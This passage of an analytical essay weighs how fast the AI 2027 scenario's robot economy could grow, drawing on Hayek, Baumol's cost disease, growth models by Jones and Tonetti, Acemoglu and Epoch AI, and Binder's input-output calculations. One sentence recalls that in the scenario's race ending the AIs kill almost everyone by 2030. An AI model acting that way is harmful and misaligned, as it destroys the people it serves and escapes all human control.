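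This is a strong answer to the argument about idle machines and half-empty ships. Millions of AI copies that share what they see are more like millions of people on the spot than a ministry reading monthly reports. The planner in the zones also has an easier task than the one Hayek considered, because its main goal is more industrial capacity and it doesn't have to guess what a whole population wants to buy.

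Some knowledge is harder to collect. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi later described skills that people use but cannot explain, such as judging by feel whether a bearing is seated properly. An AI might infer these skills from thousands of hours of video of fitters at work, though it may need force sensors or practice of its own. Other knowledge does not exist until somebody tries something. No worker in 2017 knew how the Model 3's robots would handle the mats, so a planner could not have found out by asking the workers.

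Incentives remain a problem wherever people and outside firms are involved. Soviet factory managers often hid spare capacity so that planners would set them easier targets. A gearbox maker outside the zones could exaggerate its lead times to get a higher price, and a worker might not want to show an AI how to replace him. AI 2027's planner would depend on such people most in its first months. The problem might almost disappear among copies of the same AI, which Alexander compared to a company staffed by identical twins who have never betrayed one another.

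Patel accepted that the copies might share a goal but doubted that they would know how to run an organisation of that size, which nobody has run before. Patel thought they might take five years to learn, rather than the six to eight months in the scenario. Kokotajlo answered that an AI thinking 50 times as fast as a person would experience five years as 250, which he thought was more than enough. The extra thinking time would help the AIs design the organisation, but they would still have only five years of deliveries, breakdowns and finished robots to learn from.

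Prices would also keep much of their use. Within the zones, a planner can calculate what an extra reducer is worth to its plan and use that value as a price when deciding whether a batch should go into new robots or into the machines that make reducers. For anything it buys outside, it could judge scarcity from market prices, as long as its own orders were not so large that prices shot up before suppliers could respond. Large companies already combine internal planning with outside purchases in this way, so Hayek's argument gives more reason to expect serious mistakes in the zones than to expect planning there to fail.

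### Whether superintelligence can avoid slow experiments

Much of the conversation between Patel, Alexander and Kokotajlo was about how much a superintelligence would have to learn by trial and error. Patel, who is not an economist, argued that inventors have usually made progress by trying things, often before anyone understood why they worked, as when the steam engine came before the theory of thermodynamics. Inventions also depend on unrelated industries, as deep learning depended on chips developed for video games. If curing cancer requires simulating a cell on modern chips, Patel said, a million superintelligences in the 1960s would have had to build the whole chip industry first.

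Kokotajlo agreed that the AIs would need real experience, and pointed out that AI 2027 leaves out faster stories in which an AI designs nanotechnology by pure thought. He gave three reasons why the learning might take about a year:

- there would be about a million AIs, comparable in number to the world's leading researchers;
- they would think 50 to 100 times as fast as people;
- most importantly, they would learn more from each experiment than the best human scientist.

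Alexander added that they would look for the route to a goal with the fewest obstacles, and that a million robots a month could run many experiments. That many robots could help only after the build-up had succeeded.

Patel did not accept SpaceX as a precedent because, even with some of the most competent people in the world, the company needed two decades of unexpected rocket failures to get from a small rocket to a very large one. Kokotajlo asked him when a robot economy could carry on without people if superintelligence and political support arrived in early 2028, and Patel guessed around 2040. Kokotajlo summed up their disagreement as ten years against one. He was fairly confident about ordinary robots, which several companies already made, but much less confident about nanotechnology. Alexander put the chance of things moving as fast as in the scenario at only about 20%.

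Alexander suggested that if engineering today is half simulation and half testing, AIs might quickly move to 90% simulation and 10% testing. If the total amount of work stayed the same, physical testing would fall by a factor of five. That happens to equal AI 2027's multiplier, but Alexander offered the percentages as an illustration and had not measured them.

Learning more from each trial would lower the learning curve without changing its slope. In discussion of Forethought's note, a co-author guessed that a superintelligence would learn ten times as much from each robot it built. Costs would then fall as if makers had built ten times as many robots, which is a little over three doublings of experience. If each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs would be about half as high at any given level of output. If output were doubling every two months, as it would have to for production to reach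 a million humanoids a month by the end of 2028, the AIs would be about six or seven months ahead.

Defenders of a faster timetable think the learning curve might be steeper. Modern engineers can build a rope bridge that holds on the first attempt, whereas people without physics or precise measurements might need many failures first. In that case, the advantage per trial would increase as the problem got harder. The Forethought author thought a very large one-off gain could look much like a steeper curve for a while. Forethought also expects some technological progress to come only after the industrial build-up, because researchers would need new physical infrastructure for their experiments.

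Evidence from present-day science suggests that when AI speeds up thinking, people are left waiting for tests. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years.

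In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) reports that physical experiments or data collection were the main constraint for nearly a quarter of the scientists surveyed, and for closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Codreanu, an economist at Google, told her that the study did not examine how good the untested ideas were. Hall notes that participants came from online panels, so the sample may include too many frequent users of AI. The responses are also scientists' own impressions of AI that assists them, and the survey did not address AI 2027. Still, a growing backlog of untested ideas is what one would expect if AI increased the supply of ideas faster than laboratories could add equipment.

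The effect should differ between fields. Computers can check a mathematical proof without a physical test, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects formal and theoretical subjects to speed up first for this reason. Robot engineering is an intermediate case, since software can check much of a design but not how long a joint lasts. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that when reasoning is abundant, researchers still have to choose which ideas to pursue, weighing how plausible each one is, what it costs to pursue and how much uncertainty the result would remove. A superintelligence should be very good at choosing, and would waste fewer tests.

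The tests it did choose would still take time. A finger joint that bends once every two seconds for 16 hours a day bends about 10.5 million times a year. A test rig that bends it five times a second around the clock needs 24 days to do the same, so three rounds of testing and redesign would take at least ten weeks. Testing many designs in parallel might reduce the three rounds to one. Engineers could also load the joints more heavily to wear them out sooner, but to interpret the results they would have to know how wear depends on load. For a new material, they learn that partly from joints that have run for a long time under normal loads.

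## Growth models and the tasks that stay slow

Economists have studied since the 1960s how, when most of a process speeds up, the part that stays slow limits the speed of the whole. A finger joint that needs 24 days on a test rig is a small example. This problem is the main reason many economists expect modest growth even from very capable AI. They model whole economies over decades, and they did not build their models to answer AI 2027.

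### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol observed that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slow ones take up more of it. The 2023 Gradient essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates this with an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times as fast, the economy might only double.

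Suppose this economy has 100 workers, 50 writing and 50 building, who each produce one unit a year, and people want one think-piece with every building. Writers then become 100 times as productive. If nobody changes jobs, the economy produces 5,000 think-pieces but still only 50 buildings, so most of the writing goes unused. If workers can move, one person writes and 99 build. Output of each good rises from 50 to about 99, so the economy nearly doubles.

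Construction now employs 99% of the workers, and a building costs as much as 100 think-pieces, up from one. A second hundredfold improvement in writing would free only the 1% of workers who still write and add about 1% to output. After that, the economy can grow only as fast as builders become more productive.

The history of computing fits this pattern. According to Conversable Economist, an ordinary desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at around 2% a year, as it has since 1870.

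### A ceiling on output

Economists usually describe such an economy with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. If Yᵢ is the output of task i and αᵢ is its weight, total output is

Y = [Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task's term in the sum shrinks towards zero as its output grows. Even unlimited output of one task can therefore raise total output only up to a limit set by the other tasks.

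Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use this function to find the most that automation could add. Suppose AI makes every task free except for a group that accounts for a share s of all costs. In a competitive economy, that cost share equals the group's part of the sum. When the other terms vanish, the sum therefore falls to s times its old value, and output changes by a factor of

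Y_new / Y = s^(σ/(σ−1))

With s = 5% and σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1, so output can rise 20-fold and no further.

This assumes that the people who used to do the other 95% of the work stay idle. Suppose instead that people did every task at the start, are equally good at all of them, and crowd into the last 5%. Each remaining task then has 20 times as many workers, which multiplies the ceiling by 1/s:

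Y_new / Y = s^(1/(σ−1))

The limit is now 400-fold.

| Elasticity σ | Ceiling if freed workers stay idle | Ceiling if they move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |
| 0.6 | 89-fold | 1,800-fold |
| 0.75 | 8,000-fold | 160,000-fold |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's paper on its own growth model, uses about 0.6. It bases this on long-run estimates for whole economies, which run from 0.45 to 0.87. With s still at 5% and freed workers idle, the ceiling rises from 12-fold at the low end of that range to about 500 million-fold at the high end. Those estimates measure how easily capital replaces labour, which Jones and Tonetti distinguish from how easily one task replaces another. Nobody knows the right value for an economy in which machines do nearly everything, so the ceiling is unknown too.

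### How soon the ceiling matters

A 20-fold rise is about 4.3 doublings, so an economy that doubled every year from 2028 would reach the ceiling in 2032. In the race ending, the AIs have killed almost everyone by 2030. A 400-fold rise would take more than eight years at that rate.

Growth becomes harder well before total output reaches the ceiling, but only slightly at first. The table shows how much the output of the automated tasks has to rise for total output to reach a given level, assuming s = 5%, σ = 0.5 and freed workers stay idle.

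| Total output | Increase needed in automated tasks |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.1 times |
| 4 times | 4.8 times |
| 8 times | 13 times |
| 16 times | 76 times |

The first doubling requires barely more than a doubling of the automated tasks, while the fourth requires a sixfold increase. Slow tasks therefore limit how far growth can go more than how fast it starts.

This holds only if the slow share is small from the beginning, and in early 2028 it would not be. By then, the AI systems in AI 2027 can do nearly all cognitive work, but there are few robots. Jones and Tonetti suppose that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP. Making all of it free would raise output by 50% if σ is 0.5 and by about 19% if σ is 0.3, both much less than a doubling. Many displaced workers in AI 2027 take jobs building factories in the zones. If displaced workers doubled the number of people in non-cognitive jobs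 and the stock of machines stayed the same, the 19% would become about 48%. Further growth in GDP would require more robots.

Robot production faces a looser limit. A year's 12 million robots would cost $300 billion, less than 0.3% of a world output of about $110 trillion. An industry of that size can grow many times over by drawing people and machines from the rest of the economy, while total GDP barely changes. Coey (2025) similarly argues that cost disease can hold down total growth while AI transforms broad sectors.

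Which tasks stay slow also matters. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include running a kindergarten, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and playing professional sport. A robot factory needs none of these, but it might well need another of their examples, rewiring a renovated building. Within the robot industry, the same formula applies to whichever part is scarcest, such as precision reducers.

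### Growth when automation is gradual

Jones and Tonetti build on *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, in which Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began at least 200 years ago. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The automated share approaches 100%, yet growth settles at a steady rate and the owners of machines receive only about a third of income. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend little on them, while workers concentrate on the few tasks left, which become expensive.

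With σ below one, growth explodes in their model only if machines do every task. Output then depends on machines alone. If A is what a unit of capital produces in a year, i is the fraction of output that goes into new capital, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out, the growth rate is

g = iA − δ

AI 2027's robot economy comes close to this case, because machines would eventually do all the work in the zones and most of the output would go into more machines. *GATE* puts the world's capital at about $450 trillion and depreciation at 6.5% a year. With output of $110 trillion, A is 0.24, so an economy that reinvested everything would grow by about 18% a year and double in roughly four years. Doubling every year would require about three times as much output per unit of capital. Machines that ran day and night and always had an operator might produce that much, though an industry-by-industry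 calculation would be a better test.

Jones and Tonetti, economists at Stanford, estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the country's productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower, even with better machines for the tasks already automated. To find out when tasks were automated, they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge each one year by year. They call this measurement "heroic", and their results depend heavily on it. They find that machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but if ChatGPT overestimated the rate of automation by a factor of two, the figure falls to 0.1.

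They then simulate the future in two ways, with σ at 0.3.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly gain on people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Outcome | Income in 2060 is 13% above trend | Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people |

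In the slower case, whether machines can ever do the last few per cent of tasks makes no visible difference for 75 years. Growth in both cases is far from AI 2027's roughly 95% a year. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner, because damage to a single link can do great harm.

The replies to Jones and Tonetti are mostly about dates. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner, and so expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones now presents. Coey points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that little in the model is specific to AI. Its single stock of ideas improves all tasks together, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at whichever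 task was holding them back. The model also leaves out AI that improves AI and digital workers whose numbers investors can increase.

Coey's criticism is fair as applied to AI 2027. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from past rates of improvement, while in the scenario superintelligence breaks with those rates in 2028. Their simulations are evidence against such a break, but they don't show what would follow if it happened.

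### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

The best-known low forecast is from 2024, when Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI would raise American productivity by at most 0.71% over ten years. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, sets out the assumptions. AI could affect 20% of tasks, and firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. In these tasks it would cut labour costs by 27%:

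0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 ≈ 1.2%

Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the affected work, which brings the saving down to 0.71%. Acemoglu then lowered the figure to 0.53% because the early studies of AI covered tasks that are easy to learn.

This method works for small savings in existing tasks, but it leaves out new products, faster research and any large change in what machines can do. Its inputs also describe the AI of 2023. Several other low estimates share the method or the inputs. Economists at the IMF and the European Central Bank used Acemoglu's framework, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model took its 23% figure from the same study he did. The agreement between these estimates is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones would be.

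In June 2026, Acemoglu still expected a productivity gain of about 0.55% over the next decade, with firms automating about 5% of tasks (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). He said that much larger gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", and doubted it was near. He therefore rejects AI 2027's timeline for AI but leaves open what a superintelligence could do to the economy.

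### Epoch AI's GATE model

In Epoch AI's GATE model, slow tasks also limit the gains from automating others, yet the model predicts explosive growth. Spending on chips and research buys computing power, which automates more tasks and runs more "digital workers". Both raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. They were surprised by how little the slow tasks mattered.

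The formula for the ceiling helps explain this. With GATE's elasticity, automating 30% of tasks and moving the workers to the rest can raise the effective supply of labour about 2.5-fold. Labour has a weight of 65% in the model, so output can rise about 1.8-fold. If that happened over three years, growth would average about 22% a year. Even with a low ceiling, an economy grows fast if it reaches that ceiling quickly. GATE and the Jones and Tonetti model therefore differ at least as much in how fast automation happens as in their treatment of weak links.

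Ho and Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, also tried to slow growth in the model. They assumed that AI developers capture only part of the benefits of their research, that investors are unsure how far automation will go, and that displaced workers can't take other jobs. With all three changes, growth was still 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks.

There are good reasons to distrust these numbers. The default settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. The figure astonished the economists who discussed the model in Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. The model's recommended investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Ege Erdil, the paper's lead author, has said he does not expect American growth to average 30% over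 the next ten years.

For AI 2027, a bigger problem is that GATE leaves out robots. When Epoch AI announced GATE in March 2025, it acknowledged that in the model, disembodied AI can replace human labour in every task, although in practice it would often need machines to do so. The model omits the step in the scenario that economists and engineers find hardest to believe. It also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, and including that progress would make growth faster.

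In a 2024 model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Cunningham also summarises, AI automates all work within 20 years and growth rises to about 18% a year. If full automation takes only five years, output doubles every four years. The model's assumptions about what AI can do are nearly the same as AI 2027's, but growth is still several times slower than in the story.

### Adjustment costs and time to build

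Some parts of growth models do bear on the first months of a build-up. One is adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding quickly. In *GATE*, adding an amount I of capital to an existing stock K costs

I + aI² / 2K

where a is a period in years, set at one for ordinary capital. If g is the yearly rate of new investment relative to the existing stock, each dollar's worth of new capacity costs 1 + ag/2 dollars. An industry expanding by 5% a year pays 2.5% extra. One that doubles in a year pays about 35% extra.

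British data from 1970 to 2000 suggest that a lies between one and three years. If the formula held for robot factories doubling every two months, the pace needed for a million humanoids a month, each dollar's worth of capacity would cost about $3.10 if a were one year and about $7.20 if it were three. If superintelligence made expansion five times as easy, cutting a from one year to a fifth of a year, the cost would be about $1.40. OpenBrain could probably pay any of these prices. But economists estimated the formula from much slower expansions, so all three figures extrapolate far beyond the data.

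The formula also lets a buyer who pays enough have the new capacity at once, whereas real factories take a minimum time to build. *GATE* cites a study of 635 chip plants built between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from the start of construction to production. Epoch AI accounts for this delay only by making rapid growth in computing more expensive. If the model had a fixed construction time, extra spending would add no capacity until the first plants opened. At human speed, refitting a car plant would take up much of 2028.

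Jones and Tonetti's simulations have no adjustment costs or construction delays, so new capital is available as soon as it is paid for. Investment is fixed at 20% of GDP. Adding delays would make growth slower, while letting investors respond to the high returns on AI would make it faster. The slow growth in the simulations is therefore little guide to how long a factory takes to open.

### Cowen's half a percentage point

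Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, applies cost disease to institutions as well as tasks. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, published in February 2025, two months before AI 2027, he guessed that AI would raise annual economic growth by about half a percentage point. If growth rose from 2% to 2.5%, output would double in 28 years instead of 35.

Cowen, who is not pessimistic about the technology, argues that government and heavily subsidised sectors already make up a large part of the economy and will be slow to use AI well. To convince someone in the AI industry of this, he suggested having them sit in on a university faculty senate meeting. As AI makes other sectors more efficient, these slow sectors become a larger share of the economy. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the American drug regulator would still have to approve them, and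 approval would then limit how quickly new drugs became available.

Another of his arguments uses the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model describes work in which the weakest member of a team limits how well the whole team performs. In basketball, for example, opponents can keep passing to whichever player the worst defender is guarding. He argues that when people work with AI, the people will soon be the weakest members, so much of the additional intelligence goes to waste.

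This is a plausible account of hospitals, universities and ministries. It applies less well to the special economic zones, which AI 2027 introduces to avoid such institutions. The O-ring argument has more force there during the first months, when AI-coached workers still do most of the assembly, but it weakens as robots replace them.

Cowen also doubts that any standard growth model can settle the matter. He thinks AI does not fit neatly into the models as more labour, more capital or higher productivity, and compares it to Star Trek technology falling into somebody's backyard. He calls his estimate of half a percentage point "very much a guess". He bases it largely on the history of American growth, which has rarely strayed far from 2% for long, despite electricity, cars and computers.

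### Whether AI makes workers reproducible

Defenders of faster growth reply that no earlier invention made it possible to build more workers. A tractor replaced farmhands, but it did not create more people for the jobs tractors couldn't do. The number of workers still depended on births and migration. Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, describes the change in the model as turning labour into something an economy can accumulate. If investors can build another worker whenever wages exceed the cost of one, labour is no longer scarce, as it has been throughout the record of 2% growth.

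On this view, a model that treats AI only as a tool has limited growth built into it, because the number of people using a tool limits output however good the tool is. RAND, a research organisation, compared a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it can replace them completely. Annual growth was 3.8 percentage points higher on average in the second, with a median difference of 2.6 points. That is many times Acemoglu's estimate, so the choice of assumption greatly affects the result. It is also a small fraction of the growth in AI 2027, even though RAND meant it as an upper bound and assumed that the AI was safe and successfully deployed.

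The same complaint applies in reverse to GATE, which assumes that AI will eventually do every task. The record of 2% growth can't show which assumption is right, because it comes from a period when nobody could manufacture workers.

Few robots would have been built for physical work by the end of 2028 in the AI 2027 scenario. A superintelligence can copy itself in a data centre within minutes, but each extra physical worker requires building a robot. The world has about 3.6 billion workers, so 12 million robots a year would add a third of 1% to the workforce, or the equivalent of 1% if every robot were a humanoid that did the work of three people. If yearly output then doubled every year, makers would need about eight years to build as many robots as there are workers, or between six and seven to match the work those people do.

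## Input-output accounts of an automated economy

At the world's present ratio of output to capital, an economy that reinvested everything would grow by about 18% a year, several times slower than AI 2027's robot economy. But the world's capital includes many houses, shops and offices, which robots would have little reason to copy. Researchers can use industry-by-industry statistics to leave most of these out. On that basis, an economy of machines that build machines could double about as fast as in AI 2027, although today's economy would need years to reach that speed.

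### Leontief's tables and von Neumann's maximum

In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief began to record what each industry buys from every other. An input-output table might show how much electricity and ore go into aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he missed by only about two percentage points. American statisticians still compile such tables, along with tables of the buildings and equipment each industry owns. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to use figures like these to calculate the fastest rate at which a whole economy can grow.

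Suppose an economy has only workshops, which make machines, and power stations. The machines need no workers and never wear out.

| Yearly output | Electricity used up | Machines that must be in place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 machine | half a unit | 1 |
| 1 unit of electricity | none | 2 |

The workshops use 50 units of electricity to make 100 machines a year. The workshops need 100 machines to do this and the power stations need 100 more, so the economy's capital equals two years of its net output. If all 100 new machines go into workshops and power stations, the economy grows by 50% a year and doubles in 1.7 years. If half of them go to other uses, it grows by 25% a year and doubles in 3.1 years.

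With hundreds of industries, the calculation becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. For each unit of output, A gives the goods an industry uses up, D the goods that replace its worn-out equipment, and B the capital it must have in place. Von Neumann's maximum is the highest growth rate g at which all industries can expand together. In the example, if the workshops make m machines a year, m must equal g × (m + 2 × m/2), so g is one half.

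An economy reaches this rate only when its industries are in the right proportions. Suppose the same 200 machines start out differently, with 40 in workshops, 40 in the power stations that supply them, and 120 generating electricity for homes. The workshops then make only 40 machines in the first year, so capital grows by 20%. Even if every new machine goes into workshops and their power stations, capital takes a little over three years to double, and a little over two more to double again.

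### A doubling time of about a year

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) calculated the maximum growth rate for 402 American industries, using tables for 2017, the most recent available. Binder is a senior researcher at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and trained as a physicist. He assumes that AI can do any work people can do at a competitive cost, but no superintelligence or other new technology. His essay does not mention AI 2027.

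Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. With construction lags, it would still double in well under two years, and if it reinvested only half of its output, it would double every 20 months. He measures physical output rather than GDP because goods made without people would become so cheap that their prices would be a poor guide to how much the economy was building.

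The technical work behind the essay is Binder's four-part series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), published on the forum LessWrong. The table converts the growth rates in the first part of the series into doubling times in months. Each row adds an assumption to those in the rows above.

| Assumption | Plants run as now | Around the clock, with normal stoppages | Never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
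| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery take time | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Owners reinvest only a little over half of output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. If it reinvested everything, it would double in 9 to 14 months, which agrees well with AI 2027's estimate of about a year for autonomous zones. The essay's doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half seems to leave out construction lags and more expensive mining, since the series gives 26 months for a similar case that includes them.

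In this calculation, construction rises from 4.7% of American output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. The automated economy can also reinvest far more than today's, in which people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. Binder finds similar maximum growth rates in other rich countries. He could not find reliable data for China, but he expects its maximum to be somewhat higher because its industry uses more labour and less machinery.

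Robots account for only 1.4% of the fast-growing economy's output. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers by working day and night. The essay claims that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computers would not affect growth significantly, but in the technical series such a rise lengthens the doubling time from 15 months to 25 if plants run as they do now, and from 11 months to 18 if they run around the clock.

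Energy is a bigger constraint. Building enough capital for an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of the world's oil reserves. An economy that ran on solar power with four hours of battery storage would double in about 18 months, not counting construction lags. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder agreed with a reader that four hours was not nearly enough, so the true doubling time is probably longer.

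Construction lags matter more the faster an economy grows. If each dollar of capital produces a dollars of new capital a year, and that capital starts work after a lag of L years, the growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL)

Growth at rate g compounds continuously in this formula, so the doubling time is ln 2 / g. With an average lag of three months, each dollar of capital must produce about 70 cents of new capital a year for the economy to double every 14 months. For it to double every two months, roughly the pace required in AI 2027 if its robots are all humanoids, each dollar would have to produce about $12 a year. A self-contained robot economy could hardly do that with known methods, so the zones would have to rely on outside suppliers at first.

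### Missing parts and missing limits

Nobody made general-purpose robots in quantity in 2017, so Binder had to invent an entry for the robot industry. The industry's purchases are a weighted average of those of machinery (40%), electronics (30%), motor vehicles (20%) and electrical equipment (10%), and its factories have the same capital as car factories. Precision reducers, the gearboxes for robot joints, have no entry of their own, so the model treats their makers as able to expand as easily as the average machinery maker. It therefore cannot show the shortage that Denain and Rivière found.

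Advanced computer chips raise the same problem. One reader expected them to be the main limit on a yearly doubling because chip plants are complex and slow to build. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital the economy needs, and that makers can compensate for long lead times by building more plants. But he had not studied the question in detail, and he conceded that a larger industry in his tables might mask a chip shortage.

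In Binder's model, doubling every industry's capital and supplies always doubles output. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* identifies a similar assumption in forecasts by Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, and by the AI forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. These forecasts draw on the AK model, in which output rises in proportion to capital. That assumption is reasonable if robots can do all the work, but robots do not create more land, rich ore or permission to build.

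Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. That seems largely right. In an early draft, for example, Jones and Tonetti found that faster automation would raise output by only 4% by 2040, with people still doing some essential tasks. But Binder's calculation assumes that AI developers and robot makers have already solved the problems of automation, so it is no evidence that they will do so by 2028. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, similarly complained that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood".

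### The transition from today's economy

Like the example in which most machines supply homes, today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition using 71 industries. An imaginary planner chooses where to invest, and in the basic version people keep consuming as much as they do now.

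Machinery and metal production double within months because they start from a small base. Utilities, mainly electricity, grow the slowest of the essential industries because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's overall size. The table gives the number of years utilities need to double and quadruple their present output.

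| Utilities output | Plants run as now, no construction lag | Around the clock, no lag | Around the clock, half-year lag, half of output saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Four times today's | 6.2 | 3.8 | 6.6 |

In the essay, Binder therefore expects total output to take several years to double, and electricity about four years. Prices of physical goods would rise at first because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. More people might work in factories during the boom.

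Extra investment would speed up growth, but with diminishing returns. In a simplified version of the model, investors divert part of the existing economy's output into a separate automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If they divert 13%, roughly equal to all American investment in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they divert 0.1%, it takes about twelve. Investing 130 times as much shortens the doubling time by only about seven years because most of the growth comes from the automated sector reinvesting its output. The trillions of dollars that Wall Street invests in AI 2027's scenario would probably fall between these two cases.

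The number of robots in Binder's economy rises from near zero to about 20 million around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth, if plants run around the clock. Because the total doubles every year, a stock of 20 million implies production of about 14 million a year, close to AI 2027's 12 million. Binder's economy therefore takes nearly four years to reach roughly that rate, compared with about six months or less in AI 2027.

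The comparison is a little unfair to AI 2027, because Binder's planner builds only as many robots as the growing economy needs. At his prices, 12 million robots would cost a little over 1% of American output. At one kilowatt each, they would use about 12 gigawatts, or 2 to 3% of the country's average electricity demand. A planner who put robots first could build many more before the power supply doubled, if the parts were available. Binder's figures are much stronger evidence against "stratospheric" growth of the whole economy in 2028 than against a million robots a month.

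AI 2027 also predicts that the robot economy will cannibalise existing equipment early on. Binder tests this by letting his planner demolish or convert old capital, and finds that it saves a few months at most, even on unrealistically generous assumptions. Most existing capital either already supplies things people need or, like housing, is of little use for building factories. The zones are much smaller than a national economy, so they might gain more from converting a few well-chosen car plants.

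Dividing Binder's four years by AI 2027's factor of five would be a mistake, because his planner already knows what every industry needs and never makes a bad investment. A superintelligence could not save time simply by managing better, but it could still build faster or find better methods. Eliminating construction lags altogether would shorten the first doubling of utilities to 2.4 years.

Better methods might save about as much again. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy could double every four to eight months using only methods that already exist or once did. It could stop building offices and driver's cabs, and make cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since an economy that doubles every year has little need for a machine built to last 30 years. It could also return to older techniques. A steel mill of 1947 might need fifty workers where a modern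 one needs five, but it needed less machinery for each ton of steel, so it would be the better choice once robots had made labour cheap.

Binder is most confident about the savings from removing offices and other things that only human workers need. Those savings alone would cut the doubling time to between nine and ten months. If all the improvements together doubled the speed of the transition, and construction took no time, utilities would double in a little over a year. Even then, the whole economy would grow more slowly in 2028 than AI 2027 suggests.

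Much faster growth may be possible eventually. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers how quickly an energy system could generate as much energy as was used to build it. Thin solar panels designed to last one year instead of 25 might do so in days. If energy were the only limit, the economy could then double every nine to 23 days. Some of the technology is not yet in mass production, and Binder thinks complex products such as robots and chips might limit growth more than energy does.

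### Forethought's three stages

Forethought divides the industrial explosion into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robot factories replace them, and finally nanotechnology builds things with microscopic machines. The order follows from how hard each kind of work is to automate. AI can coach a worker by phone long before anyone has built a robot to replace the worker.

Forethought guesses that having AI direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. Better instructions might double what each worker produces, better management might triple what firms produce, and office workers who switched to manual jobs might double the manual workforce. Multiplied together, these gains make a twelvefold increase, which Forethought rounds down to ten. A tenfold gain in the robot industry would be enough to reach AI 2027's target if humanoids, quadrupeds and industrial arms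 all counted towards it.

This looks too optimistic for a build-up lasting a few months. Binder's figures imply that existing factories could produce only about twice as much even if their machines never stopped. The rest of a tenfold increase would have to come from running machines faster, wasting less, or installing more machines. Better management could help with all three, but there is a limit to how many gears a grinding machine can cut in an hour.

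For the first robot factories, Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year, using two methods:

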